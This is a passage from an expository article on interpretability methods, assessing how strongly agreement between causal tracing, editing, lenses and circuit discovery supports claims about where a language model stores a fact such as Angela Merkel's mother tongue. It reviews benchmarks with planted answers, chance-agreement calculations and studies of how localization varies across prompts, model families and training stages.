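| Prompts | All the methods | Each method finds layers that guess "German" from the sound of the name. | Add a person whose name suggests the wrong language. |
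| Answer token | All methods that score "German" | Each method finds layers that supply Merkel's nationality, because the word is the same. | Add an Austrian, whose nationality and language are different words. |
| Unembedding | The lenses, and decoded outputs of attention or MLPs | "German" first appears at the same late layer because earlier layers represent it differently. | Train a classifier on the vectors of other people and apply it to Merkel's. |
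| Derivatives | The Jacobian lens and attribution graphs | Both misjudge the same layer because it responds differently to small and large changes. | Replace the whole vector and run the rest of the model normally. |
| Interventions on the same vectors | Causal tracing, locking and swaps of lens directions | Each finds the layers where changing the vector at "Merkel" has the most effect, even if an earlier layer retrieved the fact. | Edit the weights or block attention instead. |
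| Edit layer chosen by causal tracing | Tracing followed by editing | A successful edit appears to confirm the traced layer, though it would have worked elsewhere. | Make the same edit in every layer. |

The prompts and the answer token matter most because they can affect every method at once, like the shared flaw in the example. Lan and colleagues recommend running activation patching on several distributions of prompts and recording how the outcome varies. However, a prompt about another person tests a different fact. If the methods go wrong for a Polish speaker with a German-sounding name, they may also have gone wrong for Merkel, but this doesn't prove it. For Merkel herself, the researcher can vary the wording and use a multiple-choice question whose answer is a letter. This removes the dependence on the token "German", but not the possible confusion between language and nationality.

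Two methods can agree on a wrong number because both rely on the same derivative. Suppose a neuron's output is $\max(0, x-3)$, and its input $x$ is 5 for Merkel and 0 for Bill Gates. At $x = 5$, the output changes by 1 for each unit of input, so a method based on the derivative predicts that replacing Merkel with Gates will lower the output by 5. The output actually falls by only 2, from 2 to 0. Both methods would overstate the neuron's effect by the same factor of 2.5, so their agreement would be no reason to trust the number.

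Normalization can cause a similar error. Zhang and colleagues note that the additive structure of the residual stream supports both the logit lens and causal mediation analysis, which includes causal tracing. Their equations, like those in many interpretability studies, leave out normalization. But normalization rescales the whole vector, so the effect of one component depends on all the others. Attribution graphs and many calculations of a component's direct effect hold the scale fixed. They can agree that an MLP adds a certain amount to the score for "German" even if removing the MLP would lower the score by less. Researchers can check for this by letting the model recalculate the scale after each intervention.

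The choice of edit layer is the easiest of these problems to fix. Stegenga mentions that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones, so some of their later agreement is unsurprising. Similarly, causal tracing is a sensible way to choose MEMIT's layers, but the success of the edit then isn't an independent test of the tracing result.

Some flaws affect only some of the methods. If a flaw with a 5 percent chance of occurring affects two of the three methods, three positive results have a likelihood ratio of about 30, compared with 9.3 if it affects all three. So it is worth adding even one method that avoids the most worrying flaw in the table.

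### Conditions for strong evidence

Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if their results concern the same claim. A successful edit is evidence about where a fact is stored, and a logit-lens reading about where it can be decoded, so the researcher can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios, even if the layer numbers match.

For agreement to be strong evidence, the methods must also fail in different ways. For each pair of methods, the researcher should list the table entries that apply to both and estimate how likely each is to produce the observed agreement. A rough estimate is much better than silently assuming the chance is zero, as researchers usually do.

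Researchers should fix their predictions in advance, including the layer range, the token position, the metric and the threshold for success. Suppose someone tries five settings of each method, such as different noise levels and window sizes, and counts the method as positive if any setting is positive. If the settings behave independently, a method that gave a positive result for 20 percent of false claims will now do so for 67 percent. For true claims, the rate rises from 80 to nearly 100 percent. The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate therefore drops from 4 to 1.5 for each method, and the combined ratio for three methods drops from 64 to 3.3. Real settings overlap, so the loss is usually smaller, but readers cannot correct for it unless they know which settings the researcher tried.

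Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if they had a real chance of disagreeing. If an edit succeeds 99 percent of the time in the right layers and 97 percent of the time in the wrong ones, success is only 1.02 times as likely in the right layers, so it is weak evidence of where the fact is stored. This is a practical concern because edits at randomly chosen sites have sometimes worked well. The researcher needs a test that edits in the wrong layers often fail, such as whether the edit carries over to new wordings without changing other facts, and needs to know how often they fail it.

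Finally, rival locations should fail the same tests. The probability of the results if the claim is false is an average over all the ways in which it could be false:

$$P(E \mid \neg H) = \sum_j P(E \mid R_j)\, P(R_j \mid \neg H)$$

where each $R_j$ is a rival. One rival for Merkel's mother tongue is that MLPs in layers 3 to 12 store it and those in layers 13 to 22 only pass it on. Suppose this accounts for half of the probability that the claim is false, and that it predicts each positive result just as well as the claim does, with probability 0.8. Even without a shared flaw, three positive results then have a ratio of only about 2 instead of 64. More results of the same kind could never raise it above 2, because the rival predicts them all equally well.

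The researcher can separate the claim from the rival by running every test on layers 3 to 12 as well, and adding a test for which the two imply opposite results. For example, the researcher could keep the vectors at "Angela" and "Merkel" unchanged after layer 12. The model should then stop answering "German" if layers 13 to 22 supply her mother tongue, but keep giving that answer if the earlier layers have already supplied it.

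## Checking the methods against known answers and against chance

Calculating a likelihood ratio for a method requires knowing how often it points to particular layers when the fact is stored there, and how often it does so when the fact is stored elsewhere. Researchers can't measure either rate on ordinary models, because nobody knows where those models store their facts. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one method against another measures only whether the two agree, not whether either is right. Researchers have therefore made models for which they know the answer, either by writing new information into weights they choose or by training a network to follow a known algorithm.

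### Planting information in chosen weights

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted new sentences in randomly chosen MLP neurons. The sentences were 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which the models could not have seen in training. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1 percent of its neurons at random across all layers, and trained only the value vectors of those neurons until the copy had memorized the sentence. In GPT-2 XL, this is about 307 neurons out of 307,200. They then used five methods to look for the planted neurons, marking the same number in every layer. The table gives the share of planted neurons that each method found:

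| Method | What it does | GPT-2 XL, 0.1% marked | GPT-2 XL, 0.5% marked | Pythia 6.9B, 0.1% marked | Pythia 6.9B, 0.5% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learns which neurons to keep, with nearly all-or-nothing choices | 47.5% | 68.0% | 46.4% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | Does the same but allows partial choices | 35.4% | 69.5% | 48.5% | 71.0% |
| Zero-out | Removes one neuron at a time | 14.3% | 31.9% | Not run | Not run |
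| Integrated gradients | Adds up derivatives as activity rises from zero | 13.8% | 29.7% | 29.3% | 39.6% |
| Activations | Multiplies a neuron's activity by the length of its value vector | 7.5% | 30.6% | 34.0% | 59.5% |
| Random choice | | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Every method did far better than chance, but even the best missed about half of the planted neurons when it marked as many as there were to find, so about half of its marks were wrong. When Hard Concrete marked five times as many neurons in GPT-2 XL, it found 68 percent of the planted ones, but about 86 percent of its marks were wrong. Removing neurons one at a time found only 14 percent. Chang and colleagues think the first two methods did better because they consider many neurons together.

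These scores measure how well each method finds planted neurons within a layer, not how well it finds the right layer. The planted neurons were spread evenly over the model, and each method marked the same number of neurons in every layer. The methods found fewer of the planted neurons when the number of marks could vary by layer. The models also memorized the sentences word for word, whereas a model that has stored Merkel's mother tongue as a fact should produce it in answer to many different questions.

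In a second test, Chang and colleagues used passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training, such as poems, quotations and software licenses. They didn't know where these were stored, so they switched off the neurons that each method marked. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5 percent of neurons marked by Hard Concrete made the model lose 57.7 percent of the target passage, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons. The model also lost 14.7 percent of the other memorized passages, which means many of the neurons were not specific to the target. In GPT-2 XL, switching off about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers erased more of a passage than switching off the same number in any single layer except the first. Switching off neurons in the first layer also damaged the other passages. For memorized text, at least, it is probably too narrow to name a single layer as the location.

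Boglioni and colleagues planted facts about people, which is closer to the Merkel case. They took 1,200 synthetic profiles, with details such as birth city and email address, from an existing dataset. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. During further training, ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.

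They then applied knowledge-removal methods to three of the groups and checked whether the planted weights had changed more than the others. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight ranks above a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515. It still removed the information almost as well as a method that was given the planted locations and scored 0.915. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, also scored near 0.5 and was the least effective at removing the information.

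This is further evidence that changing a model's answer doesn't require finding the weights that store it. It is only weak evidence against causal tracing, because Boglioni and colleagues did not run it and instead relied on earlier advice about which layers AlphaEdit should edit. The planted weights were also scattered at random through nearly all the layers, so a method that chose layers well but changed every weight within them equally would still have scored about 0.5.

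A better test for location claims would plant facts in whole blocks of layers. Researchers could teach GPT-2 XL the mother tongues of 100 invented people, one person per copy of the model. For 50 people they would train only the MLPs in layers 13 to 22, and for the other 50 only MLPs in other layers. Someone who didn't know which layers had been trained would then run causal tracing, an editing test and circuit tracing on every copy. If causal tracing pointed to layers 13 to 22 for 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second, its likelihood ratio would be 0.8/0.2 = 4. But with only 50 people in the second group, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 34 percent. Even if the 0.8 were exact, the ratio could be as low as 2.4 or as high as 8.

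The same experiment would measure how often the methods fail on the same person, and that measurement would replace the guess about a shared flaw. Its main weakness is that a model may store a fact differently when training can change only ten layers.

### Transformers with known circuits

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides known circuits to check methods against, much as planted data provides known answers about weights. It contains 86 small transformers, nearly all of which carry out a short program, such as computing the fraction of tokens so far that are a particular letter. The existing tool Tracr can compile such a program directly into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are zero, so the model is a poor stand-in for a trained one.

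Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to copy the compiled ones. In each training step, they ran both models on two inputs and replaced a component's output on the first input with its output on the second. They penalized the new model if its answer then differed from the compiled model's. They also penalized it if replacing a component outside the intended circuit changed its answer. Without this second penalty, components outside the circuit performed part of the computation.

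They ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these models. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components (p ≈ 0.0004). If one score is drawn at random from each method, ACDC's is higher about 74 percent of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits worked out by hand, found little difference between the two.

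Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from a single derivative, did poorly. A version that averages the derivative over several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the derivatives in their models were unusually small, perhaps because they had trained the models to perfect accuracy. The poor result could therefore be due to the benchmark rather than to the use of a single derivative.

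The known circuits are also imperfect, because setting components outside them to zero sometimes changed the answer, although replacing those components with their average output did not. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple models can't be trusted on large ones. But success on the simple models doesn't show that a method will work on large ones, because each simple model runs only one algorithm and none of them has to look up one fact among thousands.

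### How often methods agree by chance

A researcher can calculate how often the methods would agree by chance without training any models. Suppose three methods each mark five consecutive layers, chosen at random, in a model with 32 layers. Each five-layer window can start at any of 28 layers. The three windows share a layer exactly when their lowest and highest starting layers are at most four apart.

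To count these cases, fix the lowest starting layer. All three windows must start there or within the next four layers, which gives $5^3$ combinations, but $4^3$ of them don't use the lowest layer at all. That leaves $125 - 64 = 61$. This count applies to each of the first 24 starting layers. If all three windows start in the last four positions, they always overlap, which adds $4^3 = 64$ cases. The probability is therefore

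$$\frac{24 \times 61 + 64}{28^3} = \frac{1{,}528}{21{,}952} \approx 7\%$$

Now suppose that, whatever the fact, all three methods mark windows within the same 16 middle layers. Each window has only 12 possible starting layers, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{8 \times 61 + 64}{12^3} = \frac{552}{1{,}728} \approx 32\%$$

The baseline rises further with wider windows or a looser definition of agreement:

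| Chance agreement between three methods | Windows anywhere | Windows in the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, windows of 5, all three share a layer | 7% | 32% |
| 32 layers, windows of 5, at least two share a layer | 69% | 99% |
| 48 layers, windows of 10, all three share a layer | 15% | 70% |

The last row matches the size of GPT-2 XL and the ten-layer windows that Meng and colleagues used. If methods tend to favor the middle half of that model, three of them will overlap 70 percent of the time even when none of them detects anything about the fact.

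Causal tracing may favor the middle layers, if restoring a vector helps most partway up the model wherever the fact is stored. So if three methods all place Merkel's mother tongue in "the middle layers", their agreement may only reflect where interventions work in general. Agreement on a narrower claim is stronger evidence because it is less likely to happen by chance. If the methods would overlap 80 percent of the time when the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is about 11 with a chance baseline of 7 percent, but only 2.5 with a baseline of 32 percent.

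Real methods don't choose windows uniformly, so it is better to estimate the baseline by applying each method to a fact about a different person and counting how often the three windows overlap. This is Campbell and Fiske's comparison between different facts, using windows instead of correlations.

### One task, thousands of reasonable settings

The same method can also give different results when its settings change. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured this effect on circuits in GPT-2 small, using the task of working out whether John or Mary receives something. The study varied seven choices, including how to score connections, how to remove them, which metric to use and how to word the prompts, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its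 size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections. 47.9 percent of the circuits were mainly in the early layers and 43.6 percent mainly in the late ones. Two careful researchers using the same model and software could therefore publish opposite claims about where the behavior occurs.

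Part of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits of the same size, 27.1 percent of pairs led to different statements about layers, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits, so the circuits do contain some information about location, but not much. The largest circuits, with 5,000 or more connections, lower the 27.1 percent figure because they all led to the same statement. Among circuits with 10 connections, 45 percent of pairs led to different statements.

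The circuits did not tend to succeed on the same prompts, which suggests they were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. If they had been, the different statements would matter less. Once Mahale allowed for the agreement expected from the circuits' overall accuracy, almost no agreement remained (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). Requiring everyone to use the same metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but 59.4 percent of pairs still disagreed.

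These figures are not error rates for locating facts, because the task was not factual recall (both names are in the prompt) and Mahale tested only one small model. The mix of settings also affects the result. Under three of the four metrics, most circuits failed a rule for choosing circuit size, so the fourth metric accounted for 52 percent of the circuits that remained. Still, the study gives researchers a good reason to repeat a location test under other reasonable settings before reporting a layer.

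### Several circuits for one behavior

Some of this disagreement might remain even with perfect methods, because several circuits can satisfy the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit and run each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each of these could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways.

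The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks together reduced the number, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. They acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scale should explain why.

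The result casts doubt on the common test of running a circuit by itself, which Yao and colleagues also used for their factual circuits. Many other circuits might also pass this test, and the model may not use the one the researcher happened to find, as with backup routes.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that several explanations can be valid. It may not if the aim is only to predict or control the model. For example, someone who wants the model to give French as Merkel's mother tongue may not care which circuit the edit uses. It does matter for the claim that layers 13 to 22 store the fact, because another circuit that passes the same test could be in different layers.

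### Statistical tests for a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed stricter tests. *Equivalence* requires that the circuit and the full model each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. *Independence* requires that what remains after removing the circuit perform in a way unrelated to the full model's performance. *Minimality* requires that removing any connection from the circuit matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

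They applied the tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between John and Mary, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
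| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both GPT-2 circuits failed every test, but each reproduced the model's behavior better than most random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90 percent of the model's connections. Both also contained unnecessary connections, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of them from the John and Mary circuit, and about half from the other, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

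Passing either of the first two tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the test detected no difference or no dependence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference or dependence.

The test against random circuits is easy to adapt to other claims about location. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the proposed circuit would beat at least 90 percent of all such circuits. To pass at the usual 5 percent significance level, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100. But scattered random components are too easy to beat when the claim is about layers, so the fairer comparison is with other blocks of layers. GPT-2 XL has 39 possible windows of ten consecutive layers, but they overlap so much that they amount to only about five separate locations. The claimed window could rank first among five by luck 20 percent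 of the time, so a researcher needs to test many facts, with different predicted layers, to show that a method does better than chance.

### Certified circuits and auditing checklists

One reply to the instability of circuits is to keep only the parts that are stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts. They include a connection if it appears in nearly all the resulting circuits, exclude it if it appears in almost none, and otherwise make no claim about it, leaving it out of the final circuit. If $p$ is the chance of deleting each prompt and $\tau$ is the share of runs that must agree, they prove that the certified decisions will stay the same after any

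$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, with 99.9 percent confidence. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, their usual settings for image models, $r$ is only 1. Protecting against five changes at the same $\tau$ would require deleting about 89 percent of the prompts in each run, so it works only with a large set.

The certified circuits in GPT-2 small used 38 to 75 percent fewer connections than the ordinary ones and were just as accurate on the original kinds of prompts. This suggests that many of the connections in ordinary circuits depend on the particular prompts chosen. But the guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, not changes to the metric or the way of removing connections, such as those Mahale made. Stability also does not imply accuracy, since a useless method that always chose layers 13 to 22 would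 earn a perfect certificate. Anani and colleagues also describe work by Hadad and colleagues that certifies a fixed circuit against small changes to its input, but so far only for small image networks.

Auditing checklists cover a wider range of mistakes. Lan and colleagues recommend running a method on models with random or shuffled weights, where it should find nothing, and reporting the cases where it fails. For the Merkel prompt, a researcher could shuffle the MLP weights in layers 13 to 22 and repeat the edit there. If the edit still changes the answer, its success in the original model is poor evidence that those weights held the fact. Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep revising such guidelines, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor.

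Mahale proposes listing all the settings that a competent researcher could defend, running every one, and reporting the share that supports the most common claim. Mahale's most lenient threshold was 80 percent, and the circuits in the study reached only 41.1 percent. Reporting this share for Merkel's mother tongue would prevent a researcher from presenting one favorable combination of noise, metric and window size as the only result. It would not expose a mistake common to every setting, such as a prompt that lets the model guess "German" from the name. To catch that kind of mistake, the researcher still needs cases with a known answer.

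## Testing the location on other wordings, models and training stages

A claim about where a model stores a fact can pass comparisons with chance and with known answers, yet hold for only one form of question, one model or one stage of training. Even if tests using the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" locate the fact in the MLPs of layers 13 to 22, tests using a multiple-choice question about her mother tongue may locate it elsewhere.

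### The same fact in different question formats

Elhelo and colleagues compared formats, which they call tasks, including answering an open question, filling in a blank, choosing from four options, picking the wrong answer from two, judging a statement true or false, and answering a two-step question. The facts covered five relations, such as capital cities and official languages. They tested two versions of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2, with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

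For each combination of fact and task, they trained a mask that either includes or excludes each attention head and MLP neuron in the model. The mask had to include as few components as possible while meeting their criteria of necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Specificity covered other facts in the same task and the same fact in other tasks.

The masks were tested on wordings not used in training. For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the targeted combination of fact and task by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8 percent. When placeholders replaced the subject, restoring the components' activity recovered 69 to 102 percent of the lost accuracy. The largest model, Gemma 2 27B, showed the same pattern, with drops of 10 to 93 percent.

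At first, the researchers did not allow masks for different tasks to share components. When they lifted this rule, the masks still hardly overlapped. They measured this by dividing the number of shared components by the number in either set:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average overlap for neurons was 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. Two sets of 100 neurons with an overlap of 0.05 would share about 10.

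Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models do not keep a single copy of each fact for every task to use. They observed neither of the two effects expected from a shared copy: removing it would damage the fact in every task, and removing the components that read it for one task would damage every fact in that task.

This argument has a gap, because the training penalized masks that affected other tasks, which would have steered the search away from any shared store for Merkel's mother tongue. The restoration test doesn't rule out such a store, because the restored components may only pass on information from it. The researchers reply that any component specific to both a fact and a task must already encode which fact it serves. But a component could detect Merkel in a multiple-choice question without storing her mother tongue.

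The experiment shows that removing components can disable a fact in one format and leave it nearly intact in others, so a removal test in one format is poor evidence about the fact in general. A claim about layers may generalize better than one about neurons, because two tasks could use different neurons in the same layers.

The researchers also followed facts through 105 training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, which did not require masks. If all tasks draw on one store, a model that can give a fact in one task should also give it in any other task it has learned to do:

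$$E(f,t) \le \max\left(E(f,\text{other}),\; E(t)\right)$$

Here $E(f,t)$ is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact $f$ in task $t$, $E(f,\text{other})$ is the first at which it gives $f$ in any other task, and $E(t)$ is the first at which it can do task $t$. The prediction failed for 47.9 percent of 1,031 combinations, and for 50.3 percent in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, a model counted as able to do a task once it got just a quarter of the facts right, so some failures may reflect weakness at the task rather than separate storage.

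Facts carried over to a second task more often when the model learned them in tasks that require it to produce the answer (40 to 90 percent of the time) than in tasks that offer options (3 to 42 percent). These figures exclude true-or-false questions as the second task. Choosing "German" from a list probably requires less knowledge than producing it.

Letting the model reason in writing before it answers can also change the result. When Gemma 2 9B had to name the country a landmark is in, removing the task's own components lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent for direct answers, but by only 12 to 30 percent when the model reasoned first. Removing the most damaging of another task's components lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 percent with reasoning. The model may reach the fact through other tasks' components when it reasons, so any account of where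 a fact is located should include whether the model reasoned before answering.

### Attention and MLPs in different model families

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* applied causal tracing to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered CounterFact prompts. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a larger effect than restoring attention outputs. In the smaller Qwen and DeepSeek models in the main comparison, restoring early attention outputs had a notably large effect.

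The researchers then repeated Meng and colleagues' test of holding attention or the MLPs at their corrupted values during restoration, choosing the layers where each had its most concentrated effect. The table shows how much of the restoration effect this removed:

| Model | Early component emphasized by restoration | Effect lost with attention corrupted | Effect lost with MLPs corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
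| GPT-2 XL | MLPs | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MLPs | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Attention | 0% | 84% |

The tests give conflicting results for the last two models, which the paper attributes to information bypassing the blocked attention layer. In a third test, the researchers set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and applied a version of Geva and colleagues' enrichment measure. Zeroing early attention greatly lowered this measure in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, while zeroing early MLPs did so in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B.

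All three results also fit another explanation, in which early attention in Qwen may help to identify the subject before MLPs look up the fact. Restoring attention would then recover an identity that the noise had hidden, and corrupting the MLPs would prevent the lookup. The pattern persisted with single-token names, so attention must do more than join the pieces of a name, but its output could still carry the identity of a single-token subject. The results are therefore better evidence that Qwen depends on early attention than that its attention weights store facts.

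The division between families also has exceptions. Early attention contributed to recall in GPT-2 Large, and zeroing it caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B. The paper could not explain the differences by MLP width, the number of heads, the type of attention or the size of the vocabulary. DeepSeek's models mostly behaved like the Qwen or Llama models from which the company had made them, so a model's ancestry may be a better guide than its brand. (The logit lens also gave very different results across models in Gao's study.)

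### Models that read in both directions

Masked diffusion models are a harder test of whether a location generalizes. They start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps. Each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, so the vector at "Angela" can depend on "Merkel". This removes an obvious reason for the last subject token to be special.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran causal tracing on two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and on two ordinary models of similar size. All four had an early site at the last subject token, where MLPs mattered most, and a late site at the answer position, where attention mattered most. The table gives the peak recovery at the early site for facts to which the model assigned at least 90 percent probability, along with the four consecutive layers, numbered from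 0, where editing worked best:

| Model | Type | Peak recovery | Best layers for editing | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 86% | 1–4 | 3–16% |
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 49% | 4–7 | 13–25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 93% | 7–10 | 25–39% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 67% | 4–7 | 14–29% |

The peaks were lower in the diffusion models at every level of confidence, which suggests that their recall is more spread out. LLaDA is stronger evidence than Dream that the early site generalizes, because LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and may have inherited the site. Park and Jo tested three more pairs of models, and in one small diffusion model the tracing effect peaked at the *first* subject token, although editing still worked best at the last.

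Qwen2.5 7B and Dream showed a smaller early-attention effect, but MLPs were still the main early component in both. This limits the claim that Qwen relies on attention. The cross-family study based that claim largely on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and in its traces of larger Qwen models, both attention and MLPs contributed.

The exact layers transferred less well than the general region. Qwen2.5 and Dream have the same number of layers, but their best editing windows share only layer 7. Edits to Dream worked well over a broad range of layers, so these windows do not have sharp boundaries.

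In both diffusion models, causal tracing had rank correlations across layers of 0.90 to 0.98 with a derivative-based method and with removing MLP outputs. Its correlation with editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. The LLaDA figure compares averages over many facts, so it does not conflict with the results of Hase and colleagues for individual facts.

A test may also need adapting for another type of model, or its results might lead a researcher to wrongly reject the location. With four-token answers, edits succeeded 89 percent of the time in Llama 3 but only 27 percent in LLaDA. Park and Jo had optimized each LLaDA edit for a completely blank answer, but LLaDA also processes partly filled answers as it generates text. When they included those in the optimization, the success rate rose to 73 percent with the same layers edited.

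### How locations change during training

Different checkpoints of the same model can also rely on different components. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used 160 facts to compare 40 early checkpoints of OLMo-7B with the finished model. They worked backward from each output token and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set amount.

The number of attention heads in use rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed only to answers about particular facts changed the most. From one snapshot to the next, they kept that role 48 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for general-purpose heads. At the last snapshot, their overlap with the corresponding heads in the finished model was 0.2. If each set had 100 heads, they would share about 33, whereas two random sets would share about 10.

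That snapshot came after 838 billion tokens of training, less than a third of the final 2.7 trillion, although Hakimi and colleagues describe it as just before the final model. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that heads were changing rapidly at the end of training. It suggests that the model changed how it produced answers it could already give, since accuracy had first reached 80 percent for both broad groups of facts by the 14th snapshot.

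The MLPs looked more stable, but this is weak evidence that facts stayed in the same place. The researchers treated each layer's entire MLP as one unit, and all 32 MLPs contributed throughout. The researchers acknowledge that thousands of neurons inside an MLP could have changed roles without affecting this measure.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, studied later training. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on one task while trying to preserve performance on another, and repeatedly measured the effect $I(e)$ of patching each connection $e$. The distance between the original circuit and a later one is the total change in these effects, which they then rescaled to make tasks comparable:

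$$D = \sum_e \left|I_{\text{later}}(e) - I_{\text{original}}(e)\right|$$

These are the results for Mistral, in units of $10^{-5}$:

| Task | Change in attention | Change in MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Recalling facts (FEVER dataset) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Recalling facts (zsRE dataset) | 1.20 | 0.41 |

An old claim about MLPs is therefore more likely to still hold after further training than one about attention heads, especially for facts. Some of this difference may be measurement error, because attention appeared to change more but was also measured less consistently. When Chen and colleagues compared circuits from random fifths of the same factual data, the rank correlations were about 0.87 for attention and 0.94 for MLPs.

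The researchers also trained the model on the facts they traced, so the results do not show what happens to a stored fact, such as Merkel's mother tongue, when someone fine-tunes a model on unrelated text. Circuits for three other tasks still changed even when the model had already answered every example correctly, but none of those tasks was factual recall.

For training on arithmetic, updating 800 components from the circuit found before fine-tuning worked no better than updating 800 random ones. Choosing the components from the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning worked better. For removing biological knowledge, where MLPs matter more, the original circuit had a small advantage over random choice, with a forgetting score of 0.736 compared with 0.716.

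### Finding how widely a claim holds

To find the scope of a claim about Merkel's mother tongue, a researcher should start with the prompt and model that supported it and change one thing at a time:

1. Repeat the tests on held-back paraphrases, with the same layers, metric and threshold. If the result disappears, the claim may describe a particular sentence rather than the fact.
2. Ask for the fact in another task format, such as a multiple-choice question. Intervene on the claimed layers and compare the effect with that in other layers.
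3. Search again in a second model family, including both attention and MLPs. Compare the component, token position and relative depth. A model made by fine-tuning the first one is not an independent test.
4. Repeat the tests at a later checkpoint or after fine-tuning, using facts that both versions answer correctly. Repeat them on the unchanged model with different prompts as well, to see how much the measured location varies without any training.

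A failure in another model family limits the claim's scope but does not refute it for GPT-2 XL. If GPT-2 XL can't answer the multiple-choice question reliably, that format remains untested and the claim should not include it.

Suppose the tests support layers 13 to 22 for held-out sentence completions but not for multiple-choice questions, and a second model family gives a different location. The researcher could then claim that MLPs in those layers of the tested GPT-2 XL checkpoint supply Merkel's mother tongue when the model completes a sentence. The evidence would not support the broader claim that language models store mother tongues in their middle layers.
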